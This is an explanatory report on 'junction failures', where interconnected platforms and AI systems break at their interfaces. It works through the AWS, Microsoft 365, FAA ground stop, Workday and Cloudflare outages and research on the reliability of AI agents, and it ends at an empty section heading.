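# How interconnected digital platforms and AI systems fail where they meet

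## What a junction failure is

A junction failure is a failure that comes from how two systems interact and that testing either one alone would not reveal. Marketing email offers an everyday example. Many mailing lists put a web link in the header of each message, and a request to that link takes the reader off the list. Anti-spam software often fetches every link in a header automatically. The list then registers a request to leave, and a reader who wanted the newsletter stops getting it, even though the software and the link both worked as designed. Levine, in a document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, points out that the sender has no mechanical way to tell whether a person or a program made the request. Senders worked around the problem by adding a confirmation page that only a person will click through, so leaving a list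 takes more than one click.

A junction is any point where two separately built or separately run systems pass data, load, permissions or instructions to each other. Most online services contain many junctions. Mogul, Isaacs and Welch (2017), in *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures*, note that a service such as Netflix or Snapchat can depend on dozens of underlying systems, some of which depend on each other. Every junction has an interface contract, which consists of what each side assumes about the other, written down or not. These assumptions cover formats, limits, timing, meaning and authority. In the email example, the two sides disagreed about meaning. The list's designers took a visit to the link as a request to leave the list, while the filter's designers assumed the visit was harmless.

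*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) studies the nearest equivalent in cloud computing, cross-system interaction failures. These failures come from a discrepancy between two systems, neither of which has a bug by its own specification. In one case, a disused monitor at Google reported a usage of "0" for the system that handles user identities. A second system, which sets quotas, treated the zero as the expected load and cut the identity system's quota, causing an outage that reached YouTube and Gmail. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost to an older failure of this kind, in which NASA worked in metric units and the builder, Lockheed Martin, in US customary ones. The discrepancy can also be in timing. Flink, a data-processing program, repeated its request for computing capacity every 500 milliseconds, on the assumption that an answer would arrive within that time. When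 a large request took longer, Flink added the outstanding amount to the next one, until the other system faced more than 4,000 requests.

Tang and colleagues exclude cases where one system goes down and the other cannot cope. "Junction failure" is a somewhat broader term that also includes cases where one side had a flaw of its own, provided the harm depended on what the other side did with it.

### Brittle systems and fragile links

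A brittle system works well within expected conditions but suffers "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push it just beyond them (Woods, 2018, *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*). Brittleness is a property of one system, and engineers can look for it by stressing that system on its own. When several systems are connected, the fragility of the whole comes from the links between them and can be high even if each system is sturdy.

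The best-known demonstration is theoretical. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul, 2009) compares a single network of randomly connected points with two such networks that depend on each other, so that a failure in one can cause a failure in the other. The single network falls apart when its points average fewer than one connection each, while the interdependent pair collapses below about 2.4. A more uneven spread of connections makes a single network more resistant to random failures but an interdependent pair more vulnerable to them.

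Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, argue that failures in some models of linked networks spread in ways that real ones do not. They add that these models leave out what a link makes possible, such as intelligent control of a power grid while a failure is still spreading. Using a more realistic model of a grid tied to a communications network, they found that closer coupling can lower the risk of cascading failure. So the fragility of the whole system depends heavily on what passes across the links, not just on how many there are.

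### Four kinds of junction

The cases in the sections below involve four kinds of junction, sometimes more than one at a time.

- Platform to platform: two conventional software services exchange requests, files or load, as Google's monitor and quota system did.
- Data supply to AI model: a trained model takes its input from a file, feed or sensor that another team or company maintains. Cloudflare's failure of November 2025, which involved a data file for a bot-detection model, belongs here.
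- AI agent to platform: an AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it plans, acts and observes the results. It often reaches a platform by means of an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act there with set permissions. The contract then includes authority, and a token may permit more than its owner had in mind.
- Agent to agent: two agents exchange messages or work on the same files, perhaps for different principals. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

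A company can end up with an agent-to-agent junction that it did not plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, gives the example of a service built for human customers. Once a customer sends an agent to communicate on their behalf, the company's system includes an agent that the company does not control.

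### How trouble crosses a junction

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed in its northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start of the outage to a latent defect, a fault that stays harmless until particular conditions occur together. Several copies of one program keep the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. That night, one copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that old set. This left DynamoDB's address record empty, so other systems could no longer find the database.

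A cascade followed, in which each part that failed made the next more likely to fail. The software that manages AWS's rented servers relies on DynamoDB, and its claims on those machines lapsed during the outage. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, the software had so many claims to renew that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This is saturation, when demand exceeds what a system, or the people supporting it, can handle. Hochstein (2026) writes in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that most major cloud incidents fall under saturation, networking or security.

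Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed or overloaded part of a system to another. *Failover*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the switch typically happens without human intervention or warning. Failover made the AWS outage worse. New servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines failed their health checks and failover took working capacity out of use. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off automatic failover.

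A smaller episode from the same night is close to a pure junction failure. AWS's support site moved to another region, as designed. Its designers had also set it to skip a subsystem holding account data if that subsystem failed to respond, but the contract between the two didn't cover invalid responses. The subsystem returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

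Two systems are tightly coupled when the link between them has so little slack in time or capacity that trouble in one reaches the other before anyone can step in. Theories of accidents in complex systems also use this idea. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, gives an example with two groups of servers. When one group fails, the load on the other jumps from 1,000 requests a second to 1,200. The second group runs short of resources and completes far fewer than 1,000 a second. Automatic load balancing then sends the excess to further groups, and the whole sequence may take only a couple of minutes. A service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000 will almost certainly not recover if traffic drops to 9,000, because most of its servers are down by then. If a tenth of them still work, traffic has to fall to about 1,000.

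A correlated failure is one in which several systems fail together because they share a supplier, a model, data or an assumption. AWS's call-centre product, its container services and some of its sign-in systems all failed on the same night because each relied on DynamoDB, directly or through another service. AI models can also share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

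### Two pieces of arithmetic

Suppose that a service needs ten others in series, and that each is available 99.9% of the time. For a single service, Google's *Availability Table* converts that figure into 8.76 hours of downtime a year. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them are up at a given moment is the product of their availabilities:

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

The chain therefore works about 99.0% of the time and is down about 3.6 days a year. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google addresses this problem. Under its "rule of the extra 9", anything a service critically depends on should have one more nine in its availability figure than the service itself.

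The same multiplication appears in AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, with a warning that the result is only a rough order of magnitude. Published availability figures are estimates, and suppliers often beat them. The assumption that services fail independently is also doubtful. If all ten services always went down together, the chain would lose only 8.76 hours a year. Shared failures make backups less useful, however. Two interchangeable services at 99.9% are both down for about 32 seconds a year if they fail independently, and for up to 8.76 hours if they fail from the same cause. Mogul and colleagues warn that multiplying probabilities can mislead in both directions, because it misses the risk from unknown correlations and underestimates the reliability of designs that tolerate faults.

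A larger omission is that the sum counts services only as up or down, and in a junction failure all of them may be up. Mogul and colleagues describe a router at Google that falsely reported a lightly used connection as completely full. Other programs relayed the report accurately, and the program that rations bandwidth tried to throttle traffic until the reported figure dropped, which it never did. The network was at risk of becoming unusable for some servers while every service in the chain counted as available.

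Doubling the number of systems more than quadruples the number of possible junctions. Among *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten systems have 45 and twenty have 190.

Many of those pairs never exchange anything, and the risk varies among those that do. Tang and colleagues collected 120 failures among seven widely used open-source systems, which make 21 possible pairs. The failures occurred in 14 of those pairs, with 32 between Spark and Hive, two data-processing systems, and only one between Hive and the messaging system Kafka. Counting pairs also leaves out failures that require three or more systems, as the AWS outage did, and ten systems can form 120 different groups of three.

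### What AI agents change

A programmer decides in advance how one conventional program calls another, so engineers can in principle list and test what crosses the junction. An agent chooses its inputs and actions as it runs, and small features of the junction can change its choices. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) gave six language models the same possible actions through two interfaces. One was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which presents named tools with fields to fill in, and the other was a command line, where the model writes text commands. The same software carried out the actions in both cases. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 through MCP and 56.7 through the command line. On a simulated shopping site, it scored higher through MCP, with 64.4 compared with 59.5 through the command line.

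Behaviour diverged in 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs. Some of that divergence is probably ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the interface, but a gap of 36.6 points is hard to explain that way. All six models were small or inexpensive by the standards of late 2026, so the effect may not be the same size in the strongest agents.

Agents also exchange free text, which has no fixed meaning. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes a booking agent a summary that is accurate but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the contractor, like most of the company's travellers, is an executive leaving from head office, and it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty "departure airport" field would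 have given it a reason to stop and ask.

Existing protocols for messages between agents only partly provide such a form. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), they leave large parts of a message vague or optional, so two agents can interpret a field such as "metadata" differently. The messages also rarely carry the acknowledgements and timeouts that let ordinary network software distinguish a lost message from a refusal.

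An agent's behavior can also vary from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three things that can change when an agent repeats a task under identical conditions: whether it succeeds, the path it takes and the resources it uses. In 8,000 runs with four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that every model varied its sequence of actions on identical inputs. The most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 different sequences, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2.

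Success also varies between attempts at the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five agent configurations attempt 108 professional tasks five times each. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks had results in more than one band (pass, partial or fail). A single successful test of a junction is therefore weaker evidence that it works than the same test would be for conventional software. Consistent results aren't necessarily correct either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* scored 52 of 61 consistent results on hard tasks as wrong.

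*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that a system of well-behaved agents can still behave badly, because some behaviour arises only from the interaction between them. The paper uses constructed scenarios in electricity markets and social welfare, which show that this can happen but not how readily it does.

### The choice of cases

The incidents and experiments in the following sections were chosen because they are well documented and work by different mechanisms, so they can show how junctions fail but not how common such failures are. Tang and colleagues provide a rough count for cloud platforms. They read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft's Azure and AWS and attributed 11 of them, or 20%, to interactions between systems. Those 11 outages lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them also damaged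 outside services. But cloud companies typically publish reports only on their most severe incidents, so the share may be quite different among ordinary outages. The reports also gave so little detail that the researchers had to use their own judgement in sorting them.

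## Microsoft 365 and US air traffic control, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for most of the day. The following afternoon, the United States halted departures nationwide after too many messages overloaded part of the telecommunications network behind air traffic control. Workday, a service that employers use for payroll and staff records, failed the same day. The three outages had separate causes, but the Microsoft and air traffic failures were both cascades driven by overload.

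### The Microsoft 365 outage

Exchange Online is part of Microsoft 365, a set of online office programs. Connections to it pass through gateway servers that many other Microsoft 365 services also use. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix written specifically for these servers. According to the company's preliminary report of 15 November, summarised in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the fix passed its load tests and ran worldwide without problems for more than three months, but it contained a latent defect.

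The defect caused lock contention, in which tasks wait for a lock that lets only one of them use a shared piece of data at a time. Contention inside a Windows process used up a server's processor time and memory until the machine stopped responding. The problem is worse on machines with many processor cores, because more tasks can want the lock at once. In a hypothetical case where every task needs the lock for 1% of its running time, 8 cores would keep the lock in use about 8% of the time, and tasks would seldom collide. With 100 cores, the lock would be in use constantly, and adding more cores would only lengthen the queue. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the test traffic also differed from the traffic the servers handled in actual use.

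In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: reduced gateway capacity, the shift of traffic from Teams (Microsoft's program for chat and video meetings) onto the Exchange gateways, and the daily peak in North American traffic. Microsoft attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance, but in its preliminary report it had said that an unrelated fault the day before put nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity out of service. According to Office Watch, the Teams shift was routine and happened automatically about 15 hours before the outage. The outage began at 16:20 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), or 11:20 in the morning in New York. Microsoft regards the combination of conditions as within its normal operating range and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

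When a server stopped responding, failover moved its traffic to healthy servers, where the extra load set off the same defect. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft's barriers for keeping a failure in one region from reaching others did not work, and the company did not explain why in its preliminary report. Failover also did harm in the AWS outage of 2025, but there it took working machines out of use instead of overloading them.

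Engineers could not simply restart the servers, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. They also could not quickly undo the July fix. Software companies have several ways to withdraw a faulty change, such as switches that turn off one piece of code, but these are easiest to use while the change is recent. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted by Constantin, said the usual methods would not work quickly because the fix was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that returned the affected code to its earlier state. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage, and brought servers back in batches, starting with the Asia-Pacific region and then Europe. Web browser access to email was back to normal worldwide by 14:17.

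Microsoft dates the end of the disruption to 16:10 that day, but it did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 on 14 November, after clearing a backlog of email. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that the severity varied by region, time and method of connection. The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though Redmond reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) receiving email again after nearly 18 hours. An outage of the official length limits a service to 99.73% availability for the year, even with no other failures, and uses up more than two and a half years of the downtime that a 99.9% target allows. Microsoft prevented the loss of incoming messages by giving them extra time to arrive before senders' systems returned them as undeliverable.

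The affected services also included Teams, the file-sharing services SharePoint and OneDrive, and several security and data products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on large language models, is the only product on Microsoft's list that is chiefly an AI system. Office Watch reports that the other services had trouble mostly in the parts that rely on Exchange Online, and that Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people. Copilot's problems therefore seem to have come from the conventional software it relies on rather than its language models.

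Whether this was a junction failure depends on how strictly one applies the term. The gateway servers had a defect that a heavy enough load test on a machine with enough cores might have exposed without any other system. But other systems turned the defect into a worldwide outage. Teams sent the gateway its traffic, and failover passed the load from each failed server to the next. Exchange Online also had no alternative route. Microsoft says it cannot switch away from this gateway "for scale reasons".

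### A worked example of an overload cascade

This example uses illustrative figures, not Microsoft's. Suppose 100 servers share 10,000 requests a second equally, and the defect disables any server that receives more than 120 a second.

| Situation | Working servers | Requests a second | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 14 servers out of service | 86 | 10,000 | 116 |
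| 5% more traffic | 100 | 10,500 | 105 |
| Both at once | 86 | 10,500 | 122 |
| After 10 servers fail | 76 | 10,500 | 138 |
| After 66 servers fail | 20 | 10,500 | 525 |

The service survives either change alone. With all 100 servers working, traffic would have to rise by more than 20% to trigger the defect. With 14 missing, the rest can safely carry only 86 × 120 = 10,320 requests a second, so a rise of just over 3% is enough. After that, each failure raises the load on the remaining servers. In the example they all pass the limit at once, but real traffic is spread less evenly, so the busiest servers tend to fail first and the cascade takes longer.

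The same arithmetic helps explain how Microsoft could treat all three conditions as normal. If each server without the defect could take 200 requests a second, 86 of them could take 17,200, and an extra 500 would make no difference. The interface contract between a gateway and the systems that send it traffic includes an assumption about the gateway's capacity. The July fix had made that assumption false for some servers, and the systems that shifted traffic onto them could not detect this.

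### Overload that outlasts its trigger

An overload can continue after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. In the paper's account, a system can run normally for months in a vulnerable state, with little room to absorb a shock. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, then pushes it into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there. The paper argues that although investigators often blame the trigger first, the root cause is the loop, because a different trigger could have led to the same result.

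In the worked example, if both triggers disappear once only 20 servers are left, traffic falls back to 10,000 requests a second and the 14 missing servers return, bringing the total in service to 34. Each then receives 294 requests a second, so they fail too. The service needs at least 84 servers working at once to carry its ordinary load, so restarting them one at a time will never restore the service.

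People and programs can strengthen the loop by retrying failed requests. If every request failed and was retried once, demand could reach 20,000 requests a second, and even 100 working servers would face 200 each. Engineers can break the loop by limiting traffic and retries while they restart machines. In the example, 34 servers could safely handle 4,080 requests a second, about 41% of the ordinary load.

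Microsoft's outage looked much like a metastable failure. Servers failed again under waiting traffic, and the outage lasted long after the North American peak had passed. Engineers began to install the repair at 2:20 a.m. New York time. But it was not a pure case of metastable failure. The working day was beginning in Europe by then, and the defect still limited the load each server could safely carry. The defect therefore caused some of the delay, but the published timings do not show how much.

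### The ground stop of 13 November

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, instability spread across 17 of the 22 en route centres that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs to guide aircraft between airports. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, announced a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, takes these times from the FAA's account and calls the halt the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

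The FAA attributed the instability to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That rate, 200 to 250 a second, is modest for a modern web service, but part of the network still uses time-division multiplexing, an older telephone technique that gives each connection a fixed time slot on a shared line. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that the connection attempts destabilised this older equipment. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, has said the agency spends a billion dollars a year keeping this 1980s network running.

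Early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that has run the network since 2002, had been installing a new device at El Dorado that afternoon. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. Cutting off the suspected sources seems to have been enough, whereas in the Microsoft outage the overload continued after the peak in demand had passed.

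The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them, while Burke gives nearly 10,000 cancellations. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports 1.5 million affected passengers and more than 18,000 disrupted flights over three days. This flight count does not contradict the FAA's, because disruptions include delays as well as cancellations.

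Bedford gave a fuller account to a House subcommittee on 1 December. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) traces the sequence back to 21 October, when an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the new equipment at El Dorado. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line that made the connection unstable and prevented the device from being configured properly. According to Bedford, the technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and created "a firestorm" of signals that shut the network down.

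### The dispute over the cause

L3Harris (2026) describes the problem differently. In its statement of 30 November, the company says an incompatibility between two types of network router triggered the flood, despite years of testing the network's hardware and software. It says the recent change of a telecommunications circuit from copper to fibre made the incompatibility worse. L3Harris has taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat and has asked the router manufacturer to change its software. The statement does not name the manufacturer or the router types, and it does not mention the failed attempt in October or the forced installation.

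Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), made the device installed at El Dorado. HPE says that the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". Antonio Neri, HPE's chief executive, told Burke's publication, CRN, that it was a simple bridge between the old telephone-style circuits and newer networks that send data in packets, not a router. HPE also says that it does not make the router for which L3Harris has requested new software. That would suggest the router is from Cisco, the maker of the 20-year-old routers that the FAA is replacing, but Cisco has refused to comment, and L3Harris would not say which company it had asked.

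Officials have shifted their emphasis over time. The day after the ground stop, Duffy said the cause was either contractor error or faulty equipment. He later identified a Juniper router as the trigger and criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem. At the end of November, the FAA's written account, dated 15 November, still listed the root cause as under investigation. In the House hearing, Bedford blamed "bad installation and a bad configuration" but also described a design flaw that L3Harris had not noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". At a Senate hearing the next day, Duffy said the department needs to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

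HPE and L3Harris could both be right about the equipment, because a device can work exactly as configured and still be incompatible with the equipment it connects to. The FAA says that 68 similar Juniper devices had gone into service without trouble, so a fault in the device alone is unlikely. An installer's mistake alone doesn't fully explain the failure either, since L3Harris would then have little reason to ask for new software. Most likely, a forced configuration and a faulty line exposed a mismatch between old and new equipment that had caused no harm elsewhere. It is still unclear how Amarillo was involved and why the flood reached so many centres.

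The parties mainly disagree about who should have caught the mismatch, and each has a stake in the answer. L3Harris holds a $1.7 billion contract to upgrade the FAA's telecommunications, and HPE has its product's reputation to protect. The government was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise aviation systems, $20 billion more than it had sought days before the ground stop, so it gains from an explanation that stresses the network's age. There is a precedent for installer error. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced a 2009 FAA outage, which delayed 820 flights, to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris.

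On the evidence so far, the ground stop is closer to a pure junction failure than the Microsoft outage is. A laboratory test of the new device would probably not have shown the flood, because the flood seems to have also required the older equipment and the faulty line. In response, the FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper devices and suspended new installations from 17 November. But it cannot avoid connecting old equipment to new while the modernisation continues. Bedford told the House that the FAA had converted 3,700 connections from copper to fibre and had 1,500 still to do.

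### Workday's unintended connection

Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, attributes Workday's outage on 13 November to an unintended connection between its disaster-recovery environment, a standby for when the main system fails, and its production databases, which hold the data customers are using. *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the outage locked out employees at about 11,500 businesses. *Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that workers at customers such as Walmart and Target lost access to payroll, timekeeping, leave requests and benefits. Kerravala does not explain how the connection caused the failure, so the mechanism remains uncertain. If the account is right, engineers had no interface contract to check, because they did not know that the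 two systems were connected. It would also mean that a system meant to protect the service helped to bring it down, as Microsoft's failover and the FAA's backup line did.

### The debate over AI-written code

More failures followed within days. On 16 November, United Airlines delayed departures because pilots could not get final aircraft weights, and customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase could not log in or move money for much of the day. Apple reported problems with iCloud and Apple Pay on 17 November. The day before, Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, had suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the failures. For *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) asked several experts about this idea and found little support for it.

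Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, a type of problem that is decades old, and had nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. Fong-Jones compared them to a broken traffic light at a busy junction, where cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is gridlocked. The comparison suits Microsoft's outage well, but it explains only how the trouble spread, not where the original defect came from.

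The published explanations give the claim little direct support. The ground stop began when a physical device was installed on a faulty line, in a network with decades-old equipment, and none of the parties blames newly written code. Workday's problem was reportedly a connection between two of its own systems. Microsoft's outage began with a change to code, but neither Constantin nor Office Watch reports who or what wrote it. AI could have helped write the July fix, but a person could have made the same mistake, and Microsoft's tests on machines with fewer cores would still have missed it.

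It is also unclear whether the week was part of a wider rise in outages. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of service problems, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But one failure at a service with very many users can generate more reports than many smaller failures. Over the past 30 days, Downdetector had recorded three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

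Three outages are not strong evidence of improvement either. If major outages occur independently at an average of five every 30 days, about one such period in four will have three or fewer. Bunching is also fairly common. Three outages at random times in a 30-day period will all fall within seven days of each other about 14% of the time. Similarly, the security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people see patterns everywhere and tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

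A stronger version of the claim is that AI contributes indirectly, and Walker describes two ways this could happen. AI models can find and exploit security weaknesses so quickly that institutions are hurrying to update their software, and hurried updates can cause failures. AI also lets engineers write code faster than others can review it. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering who has written on brittleness, told Walker that organisations are cutting out cross-checks, stress tests and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. Microsoft's outage shows that an inadequate load test can let a fault through, but it does not show that AI had put the testers under pressure. To establish such a link, researchers would need to know how often software changes cause outages, and whether the rate has risen at companies that use AI heavily to write code.

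## Cloudflare: a data file for a bot-detection model, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, an oversized data file crashed much of Cloudflare's network, and for about three hours many popular websites, including ChatGPT, returned error pages. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors. It keeps copies of a site's content in data centres around the world, so that pages load from somewhere nearby, and filters out attacks and unwanted automated traffic. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts Cloudflare's share at about 20% of the world's websites. The file contained settings for a machine-learning model that detects bots, and the failure began in the database that supplied those settings.

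### How the model scores a request

Requests to a site behind Cloudflare pass through a program called the core proxy, which applies the site's security and performance settings. One of its modules, Bot Management, gives each request a score. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, 1 means the request almost certainly came from a bot, 2 to 29 means it was likely automated, and 99 means it almost certainly came from a person. A model produces most of these scores by estimating the probability that the sender is human, using traits such as browser signals and technical details sent with the request. The site's owner decides what to do with the scores and might, for example, block every request that scores below 30.

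The traits the model uses are called features, and the proxy gets its list of them from a "feature file". In November 2025, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its entire network. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its outage report that the file has to go out often and fast because bot operators keep changing their tactics. The speed also made the link tightly coupled, since a bad file could reach every server before anyone had looked at it.

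### How the file outgrew its limit

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions in the database, which runs on ClickHouse software. Programs normally query a database named "default", which passes each query to underlying tables in a second database, "r0". Users already had implicit access to those tables. The change made that access explicit so that Cloudflare could set finer limits on each user's queries and keep one bad query from affecting other users.

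The query that generated the feature file retrieved the name and type of every column in one table but did not specify a database. This was harmless while users could see only the columns in the "default" database. After the change, the query also returned the columns in "r0", which filled the file with duplicates.

The model used about 60 features, and the proxy reserved a fixed amount of memory in advance, enough for 200, to run faster. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. The number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit, and the company does not explain the discrepancy.

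The newest version of the proxy checked the file's length, and the check correctly returned an error. But the code that received the error called "unwrap", which extracts a successful result and halts the program if there isn't one. The proxy crashed, and visitors saw an error page.

*Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, classifies the failure as saturation because the software had reached one of its limits. This saturation was unusual because traffic was normal and extra servers would not have helped, though they might have in Microsoft's outage a year later.

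### What stopped working

Customers' traffic began to fail by 11:28. Engineers stopped new files from being produced at 14:24 and had an older, working version in place worldwide by 14:30, when most traffic recovered. The last services returned to normal at 17:06, five hours and 38 minutes after the first errors. In its later repair plan, Cloudflare put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes but did not explain the shorter figure.

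*Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (Chapman, 2025) lists Shopify, Dropbox, Coinbase and the New Jersey Transit system among the services with problems. Anthropic's Claude had trouble too, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a rise in complaints about Character AI. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (ThousandEyes, 2025), based on ThousandEyes' own monitoring of internet services, found that requests were reaching Cloudflare's servers and failing there, so the chatbots' language models had apparently not failed. Rival AI companies suffered a correlated failure because they shared a supplier that has no part in running their models.

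The outage also kept most customers from logging in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings. The login page used Turnstile, the company's own test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile depended on the failed proxy.

Some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare by changing their sites' address records. ThousandEyes saw the first such changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X switched at about 13:40 and became reachable again, but from Tokyo the network delay rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, because X has far fewer data centres than Cloudflare. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) points out that sites that left Cloudflare also lost its protection against malicious traffic.

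### Why the diagnosis was slow

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until about 13:37, mainly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was changing the database permissions one part of the cluster at a time, and the query produced a good file unless it ran on an updated part. If half the cluster had the change and each query ran on a random part, the network would switch between working and failing about every ten minutes on average. Once the whole cluster had the change, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

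An internal error rarely comes and goes like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks from a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on entirely separate infrastructure, also went down that morning. This turned out to be a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's systems.

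The first visible symptom, errors from a data-storage service called Workers KV, was also misleading. Workers KV relies on the proxy, but the engineers spent the early part of the outage trying to repair the service itself by limiting traffic and accounts.

Gradual rollout usually limits the harm from a bad change. Here Cloudflare used it only for the database and sent each bad file to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout therefore did little to protect customers, and it made the cause harder to find.

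### Loud and silent failure

Cloudflare was moving its customers to the new proxy, and many still used the older one. When the older proxy received a bad file, it kept running but incorrectly gave every request a bot score of 0.

According to Cloudflare's documentation, a score of 0 means Bot Management did not evaluate the request. But a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks 0, so sites with such rules blocked real visitors. Google's quota system failed in a similar way when it treated a disused monitor's "0" as a real measurement.

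The new proxy's failure was immediately obvious, but the older proxy failed silently. It kept running but produced wrong answers.

| | New proxy | Older proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a bad file | Crash | Every request scored 0 |
| What visitors saw | An error page | A normal page, unless the site's rules acted on the score |
| Sites affected | Those whose traffic used the bot module | Those with rules based on bot scores |
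| Main warning sign | A surge in server errors | A rise in blocked visitors |

The silent failure did less harm in this case. At 13:05, engineers even moved Workers KV and Access, a sign-in service, back to an older version of the proxy as a stopgap. But silent failures can last much longer, because people may not know to look for them. A site loses about as many visits when a rule wrongly blocks 2% of visitors for ten days as it does in a total outage of nearly five hours.

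Wrong scores can also let bots in. A site that blocks only requests with a score of exactly 1 would have admitted every bot that morning, and it would have looked healthy to its owner. Cloudflare's email filter had a mild failure of this kind when it lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations. Mail continued to arrive, but the filter detected spam less accurately. Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

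The preferable failure depends on what the site does. A newspaper would probably rather admit some bots than go offline, but a bank might prefer to close its login page than leave it open to automated password guessing.

### Data dependencies in machine learning

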